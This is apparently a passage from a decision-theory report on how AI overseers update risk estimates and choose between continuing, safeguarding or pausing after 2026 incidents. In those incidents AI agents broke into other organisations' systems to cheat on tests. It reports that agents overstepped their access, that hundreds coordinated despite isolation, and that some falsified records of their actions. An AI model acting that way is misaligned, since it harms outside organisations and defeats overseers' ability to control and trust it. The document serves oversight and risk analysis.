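In re-runs from its incident, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's systems about 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67 per cent), but a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction to stay away lowered it to zero. A risk estimate such as 0.2 therefore means little unless the overseer specifies what the system has been told.

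### Which factor each observer revised

People who commented on the OpenAI incident of July 2026 disagreed partly because they were looking at different factors. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?*, the economist Tyler Cowen gives one reason for more worry and two for less. The incident came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which bears on ability and propensity. But a Chinese AI model he considers inferior seemed to have performed well in defence, which bears on safeguards, and as far as anyone could tell the incident harmed nobody, which bears on the size of the harm. Cowen calls the net effect "indeterminate".

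In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes both reasons for less worry. He says the Chinese model did not defend against the attack, because it only analysed the records after the attack had succeeded. If he is right, the second reason no longer holds. Against the third, he compares the incident to the first cloud of a hurricane, which brings only light rain. Someone who already knows how hurricanes develop learns from the cloud that the hurricane is real, but learns almost nothing about how bad it will be.

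Cowen is right about the direction of the third update, at least for someone unsure how harmful such incidents usually are. Suppose an overseer thinks the share of such break-ins that do serious harm is equally likely to be one in two or one in twenty. After a harmless first case, the lower rate is about 1.9 times as likely as the higher one, and the chance of serious harm in the next case falls by only a quarter, from 0.275 to about 0.21. If the same incident has raised the product of the other three factors sixty-fold, the risk still rises about 45-fold. But if the overseer's other three estimates were already high, the mild outcome could cause the largest change, and the total risk could fall.

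Alexander's estimates of the first three factors barely moved. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that AI systems had been finding ways to cheat on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best people. It argues that anyone who knew both facts could have predicted the combination, and that "none of this is conceptually new or surprising". On this view, the incident should mainly change the estimates of people who had dismissed such events as speculative. Toner's *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) also presents the incident as predictable.

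Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with METR and Redwood Research, found it far more severe than expected. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately or that one agent had started several others. The investigators instead found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of these took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. Cotra therefore mostly revised beliefs about the agents' propensities, especially how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive they were.

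Cotra and Alexander can both be right. The description "an AI breaks into another company's systems to cheat on a test" covers both one agent acting alone and hundreds working together. Someone can expect the broad event and still be surprised by which version occurs. In the terms used for awareness growth, the investigation refined a possibility that Alexander had already considered. Cotra also had evidence that nobody outside OpenAI had when Cowen and Alexander first wrote.

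Other commentators argued about what the incident implies for AI systems with normal training and safeguards. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Alexander quotes, suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the incident can't show that such training fails, though Shlegeris doesn't claim that it would have prevented the attack. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares the tests to crashing cars after removing their seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks the incident shows that AI systems need much better evaluation and isolation.

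Hanania's comparison works better for released products than for tests. A developer may restore the safeguards before release, but these incidents occurred during testing and affected real organisations. An overseer needs a separate estimate for each setting, based on the safeguards running there.

Anthropic revised its view of its own incidents more than once. In July, it expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and continued work on alignment could overcome this type of risk, citing four differences from the OpenAI incident: its own review had found the cases, its models had used a connection that was already open, the failure was more operational than one of alignment, and its newest model had stopped on realising that the target was real. By September, Anthropic had found a case that the review missed, withdrawn the claim that the failure was mainly operational, and conceded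 that the newest model's stopping may have been luck. Only the open connection remained as strong a reason for optimism as before. It supports optimism about controls, since a developer can close such a connection, but not about the models' propensity to act this way.

Anthropic's published risk ratings changed less than these explanations. In a spring assessment, Anthropic had already observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. An early version of that model had already broken into outside systems during the January test, but nobody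 discovered this until August.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell from these labels whether the estimate doubled or rose sixty-fold. The report breaks the risk into factors and includes a separate term for harm by routes outside the eight it describes. But Anthropic rates that term low mainly because it thought carefully about other routes, and an overseer with an incomplete list could say the same.

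In September, Anthropic said that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known kinds of misalignment could be, but had not revealed a new kind. Anthropic thus raised its estimate of the fourth factor, which Cowen had lowered after the OpenAI incident.

### Different priors or a real disagreement

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Two people who agree about what an incident shows can therefore still report very different changes in probability, because they started with different odds.

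Suppose two readers consider the hypothesis that AI systems trained to succeed at tasks will readily break rules to do so. One gives it a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.95. Both think an incident like OpenAI's was ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The first reader's odds go from 1:19 to 10:19, and the second's from 19:1 to 190:1.

| | Reader who started at 0.05 | Reader who started at 0.95 |
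|---|---|---|
| Incident ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true | 0.34 | 0.995 |
| Incident twice as likely if the hypothesis is true | 0.10 | 0.974 |

In the top row, the sceptical reader on the left moves 29 percentage points, while the reader on the right moves fewer than five. Alexander, who found it hard to imagine the outlook of people who changed their minds, resembles the reader on the right. Neither the sceptic's strong reaction nor the other reader's weak one would be a mistake.

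A difference between the rows reflects a disagreement about the evidence. Shlegeris and Hanania in effect argue for a lower ratio, because an incident is less informative about AI systems in general if the systems involved lacked the usual training or safeguards. Facts about the incident could settle part of this disagreement. For example, OpenAI could say which models had received alignment training. Such facts alone would not reconcile the two readers' starting probabilities.

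An overseer who publishes a new estimate should also give the likelihood ratio, so that readers can apply it to their own priors. A separate ratio for each factor works best, because an incident may be strong evidence about propensity but weak evidence about the size of the harm.

Forecasts would expose more of the disagreement. In *Act like it is science* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen asks worried people to explain how to measure the extra cybersecurity costs of AI break-ins in two or three years, to estimate those costs now, and to list the stocks or other assets they have bet against. Others can check a numerical estimate. Cowen also allows different estimates for different safety policies, which matters because worry may lead people to build better safeguards that keep costs low.

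Total cost is still a coarse test because it combines all four factors. One forecaster may get a probability of 0.003 per run from 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3, and another from 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5. If they agree on the size of the harm, they will predict the same total cost despite disagreeing about the other three factors. A hundred test runs with the route open would distinguish them much sooner, because the first forecaster expects the system to take the route about 20 times and the second about twice.

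## Deciding what to do before the estimate settles

An overseer who has just seen an AI take its answer from another company's system may have more runs scheduled for tomorrow. Letting them go ahead while waiting for a better estimate of the risk is also a decision. Reading the logs takes days or weeks, and even then estimates of the chance of another new kind of incident can differ twentyfold depending on the method.

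Suppose the next batch of 100 runs is worth $3 million to the developer, and a harmful incident costs $10 million. The overseer can continue as before, spend $1 million on a safeguard that closes the outside route, or pause. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that someone who suspects a gap in their list should add a column for it to the decision table, marked "??". The table below does this, with values in millions of dollars and assuming at most one incident per batch.

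| | No harmful incident | Harm by the outside route | Harm nobody has listed (??) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 3 | −7 | −7 |
| Add the safeguard | 2 | 2 | −8 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of harm by the outside route and r the probability of unlisted harm, the expected values are:

- Continue: 3 − 10p − 10r
- Add the safeguard: 2 − 10r
- Pause: 0

The safeguard is better than continuing if p is above 0.1, and pausing is better than the safeguard if r is above 0.2. The overseer therefore only needs to know whether each probability is above its threshold, not its exact value.

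The earlier risk estimate of 0.003 per run makes p about 0.26 for the batch. If each of the three factors behind that estimate was double its true value, p is about 0.04. If the existing safeguards tend to fail in the runs where the system takes the route, p is about 0.53. The overseer has much less evidence for estimating r.

### Acting on a best guess

With p at 0.26 and r at 0.02, the expected value is 0.2 for continuing, 1.8 for adding the safeguard and 0 for pausing, so an overseer who maximises expected value adds the safeguard. Under this rule, the overseer uses everything they know and weighs possible harm against lost testing.

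Maximising expected utility also allows more caution than people often assume. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to try it under every contingency she can name, yet reject it because of what she might have missed. Doing so still maximises expected utility if the unforeseen outcome in the "??" column is probable enough and bad enough. Similarly, the safeguard in the table earns 2 under both listed outcomes, but if r is 0.25, its expected value is −0.5 and the overseer should pause.

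The overseer still has to decide how bad the unlisted outcomes are likely to be. Steele and Stefánsson think people can judge this from experience, as when a policymaker expects the unforeseen effects of a major new technology to be harmful because earlier ones were. They report that the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin think such decisions differ more sharply from ordinary ones, because people who know that their list may be incomplete have to estimate probabilities by induction from past cases and evaluate options by rules of thumb. On this view, an overseer would keep or drop a rule of thumb such as "pause when a system does something new" depending on how well it has worked. Grant and Quiggin also argue that people whose lists have proved incomplete in complex situations should expect gaps in equally complex ones. A test that runs on many shared machines is probably complex enough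 for this to apply.

If the overseer acts on a best guess, the choice may depend on a number nobody can defend. Raising r from 0.02 to 0.25 changes the best option from adding the safeguard to pausing, and the overseer may have no evidence that favours either figure.

Steele and Stefánsson offer a partial check called Awareness Reflection. If you expect only to become more aware, the probability you give something now should equal the probability you expect, on average, to give it later. In their example, you give sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some weather you haven't thought of 0.2. If you expect to give that weather more than 0.2 once you can name it, you should raise its probability now.

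The principle doesn't apply if something such as a mind-altering drug will distort the later judgement. An overseer who expects heavy pressure to resume testing has a similar reason not to defer to their future self. The check also tests only whether the overseer's estimates agree with each other, not whether any of them is sensible.

### Using a set of probabilities

The overseer could instead keep every probability they can't rule out and look for an option that is better under all of them. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.53 and r from 0.01 to 0.15.

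| | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −3.8 | 2.5 |
| Add the safeguard | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

The safeguard is better than pausing under every probability in the set, so the overseer can rule out pausing. Continuing is better than the safeguard under some probabilities and worse under others, so the rule doesn't rank those two. The choice between them depends only on whether p is above 0.1, so that is what the overseer should investigate. The method's main attraction is that its conclusions don't depend on an arbitrary number.

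Its weakness is that it often gives no answer. If r could be as high as 0.25, the safeguard might also be worse than pausing, so the overseer can no longer rank any of the three options.

According to a recent argument about altruism, this is the normal situation for anyone trying to do the most good for the whole world over the whole future. Its first premise is that the possibilities people have thought of are a biased sample, because people notice what interests them or what their friends discuss, so the known possibilities are weak evidence about the rest. Its second is that the known possibilities are very broad. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures of very different value. Anyone who represents this uncertainty honestly ends up with a set of probability assignments that gives each option a wide range of expected values. If one option is better than another only when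 it has the higher expected value under every assignment in the set, most options are incomparable.

Suppose that research on controlling AI systems makes a takeover by misaligned AI two percentage points less likely, and a future run by well-meaning humans one point more likely. The research could still seem better than doing nothing if the human future is worth nearly three times as much as the AI's, or worse if it is worth less than a third as much. The known possibilities don't settle which ratio is right, and unknown side effects could matter as much as the known ones.

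This argument probably doesn't carry over to most narrow safety decisions. It relies on impartial altruism being unusually sensitive to unknown effects, and it is consistent with people often being able to estimate closely enough for more limited goals. An overseer deciding about the next 100 runs wants to avoid harming other organisations without losing too much testing. The overseer has logs, records of earlier surprises and a chance to correct a mistake next week. But the argument applies fully if the overseer asks whether a pause would be good for humanity in the long run, because a pause might also help a less careful competitor or change what governments do.

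When options are incomparable, the overseer still has to choose one. They can turn to reasons that don't depend on total consequences, such as a duty not to expose outsiders to a risk they never agreed to take.

### Guarding against the worst case

Under a worst-case rule, the overseer chooses the option whose lowest payoff in the table is highest. The lowest payoffs are −7 for continuing, −8 for the safeguard and 0 for pausing, so the overseer pauses. This rule needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when the probabilities are arbitrary. It is most attractive when the worst outcome is irreversible or would harm people outside the test.

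The same numbers show two problems with the rule. It ranks continuing above adding the safeguard, because the safeguard costs money and doesn't help in the worst column. It would also recommend a pause even if the probability of harm were one in a billion.

Pausing can also have a costly worst case. Anthropic says it uses cybersecurity evaluations to understand what a model can do and design suitable safeguards before release. Suppose a pause led a developer to release a model whose abilities nobody had measured, at a possible cost of $12 million. The lowest value for pausing would then be −12, and the rule would favour continuing.

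A milder version of the rule compares each option's lowest expected value across the set of probabilities. With r no higher than 0.15, these values are −3.8 for continuing, 0.5 for the safeguard and 0 for pausing, so the overseer adds the safeguard. This version is more sensible, but the overseer must again decide which probabilities belong in the set.

### Waiting for the next discovery

An overseer who has just found one gap may expect to find others soon. Suppose an investigation will show that r is either 0.02 or 0.30, and the overseer considers these equally likely. The current estimate of r is then 0.16, so adding the safeguard now has an expected value of $0.4 million. If the overseer pauses until the investigation ends, they can add the safeguard if r turns out to be 0.02, for a value of $1.8 million, or stay paused if it is 0.30, for a value of 0. The expected value of waiting is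 therefore $0.9 million before counting the cost of delay, so waiting is better if the delay costs less than $0.5 million.

The calculation maximises expected value over two steps instead of one. It supports choosing an option the overseer can undo, since a developer can end a pause but can't undo an intrusion. Steele and Stefánsson cite Quiggin's result that, within his framework, becoming more aware is worth more to people who are more risk-averse. A cautious overseer therefore has reason to wait both to avoid a possible harm now and to learn what else might go wrong.

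An overseer can nearly always expect another discovery, so expecting one could justify an endless pause. Pausing may also prevent those discoveries, because many of them come from running tests. An overseer who pauses therefore needs to search for new options in the meantime and set a date or result that will end the pause. The overseer could also restart the safest tests first and keep looking for other options while they run.

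### Whether to keep a commitment

Overseers can make some decisions in advance, such as committing to stop any run in which a system contacts a machine outside the test. A later discovery may show that they had not considered an important possibility when they made the commitment.

The game of Chicken shows why revising a commitment can be harmful. Alice and another driver drive straight at each other, and he can predict what she will do. If she has committed to keep going, he swerves and she loses nothing. If she would swerve, he keeps going and she loses 1. If they crash, she would lose 10. Alice commits to keep going, but the other driver doesn't swerve. She now realises for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

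A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment and crashes, while an open-minded Alice asks what she should have committed to if she had known about such drivers from the start. If q is the probability that she faces one, she loses 10q on average by committing to keep going and 1 by committing to swerve, so she swerves if q is above 0.1. She sets q to the probability she now thinks she should have had at the start, without counting the approaching car as evidence.

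Other people can exploit this open-mindedness. An ordinary driver who knows how Alice revises her plans can keep going to make her think of reckless drivers and swerve. She then loses 1, although a stubborn Alice would have lost nothing. Alice could refuse to revise whenever someone might exploit the revision, but then she would crash into drivers who really are reckless. No policy avoids both exploitation and crashes in every case.

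An overseer should usually revise an old commitment after a discovery, because the discovery can show that the commitment causes the harm it was meant to prevent. But they should be careful about who benefits from the revision. Suppose an AI system, or a team with a deadline, offers an innocent explanation for outside contact that the overseer had never considered. If the overseer relaxes the rule immediately, others learn that a new explanation is enough to get a run restarted. It would be safer to tighten the rule as soon as a discovery justifies it, but relax it only after someone with no stake in the result has checked. Anyone who wants testing to stop could still exploit this policy.

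An overseer can plan how to respond to harmful effects without foreseeing how an AI might cause them. After the July incident, OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a pause costs $10,000 and ignoring a true alert costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is true exceeds one in a thousand. But the plan works only where monitoring is running, and OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning had not covered the evaluations involved in the incident.

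### What the companies did

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, a day before it identified the three incidents, because it had found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. Stopping on a suspicion made sense because losing a day of testing does little harm compared with another intrusion. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later disclosed a further pause of several weeks in training unreleased models.

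OpenAI's first response, in early July, was closer to "add the safeguard". After heavy activity by its models caused an outage, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The models had regained internet access by 8 July. The repairs blocked the known route, but the harm came by a different one, as in the last column of the payoff table. The people in charge had missed the significance of the signs from May, so they had little reason to think r was high.

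The second response was much broader. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work separately before letting that work resume. OpenAI also quarantined the main model involved and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Restarting in stages let OpenAI keep learning while some work was still paused.

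OpenAI was also reacting to its doubts about Astra. On 7 August it determined that the model might meet the critical threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, and it then applied its strictest security requirements without waiting for a firm answer. It also said that it needed to go beyond the existing framework and would revise it to cover safeguards across training and release. The incident therefore can't explain all of these measures, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

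### When the EU code requires a new assessment

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when a developer has to reassess a model's risks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk.

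The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the current text. Developers have to repeat the full risk assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The code gives these examples:

| Ground for a new assessment | How it could apply to a discovery |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer named in advance has come about | The developer had written that its case depended on a sealed test environment |
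| The model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed materially | The model has gained tools that let it use a route |
| The model's use has changed materially | Customers have connected it to new systems |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | Another company's model has used a route that nobody had listed |
| Tests have proved less informative, or the assessment seems materially inaccurate for other reasons | Reviewers find that nobody traced where correct answers came from |

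For the first ground, developers have to commit in advance to a list of reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case would no longer hold. Nobody can list a possibility they haven't imagined, so the last two grounds matter more for awareness growth. Because near misses count, a developer may have to act before anyone is harmed. The reference to similar models also means that a surprise at one company can oblige another to reassess its own case.

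When someone raises a new idea but no incident has occurred, it is harder to tell whether the code requires a new assessment. A colleague's question about outside systems would require one only if it gave the developer reasonable grounds to think the old assessment was materially wrong. The developer makes that judgement first, and the code's only deadline for finishing the update is "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, which limits how long it can overlook such a question.

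The code also contains elements of several decision rules. It recognises the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment. It requires developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty, including how accurate similar past assessments were, rather than to act on the worst case. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable with that margin. A developer whose earlier assessments missed whole categories of behaviour should therefore use a larger margin, much as an overseer might raise r.

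The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The costs of overreacting

Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. These costs may be worth paying, but money and staff used this way are unavailable for other safety work.

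A broad pause stops tests that might cause harm, but it can also stop research that would reduce the risk, including tests that might reveal the harm. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, though it said in August that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads remained paused.

A harsh reaction can also discourage companies from disclosing what they find. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to conduct a review, and Anthropic then encouraged other laboratories to conduct their own. Suppose four other developers look for a similar incident only after a disclosure, and each has an even chance of finding one. One disclosure then leads to two more discoveries on average. If fear of the consequences lowers the chance of disclosure from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected number of further discoveries falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

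Reporting duties can help, but they have limits. Under the EU code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had published accounts of their incidents, so other developers could conclude that keeping quiet is safer, even if the questions are reasonable.

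Whether that conclusion is correct depends on how likely a company is to be caught. Suppose disclosure costs a company $5 million in halted work, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering an incident it conceals. Disclosure is then cheaper only if the penalty for concealment exceeds $50 million. If a regulator requires only a short, targeted pause that costs $1 million, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough.
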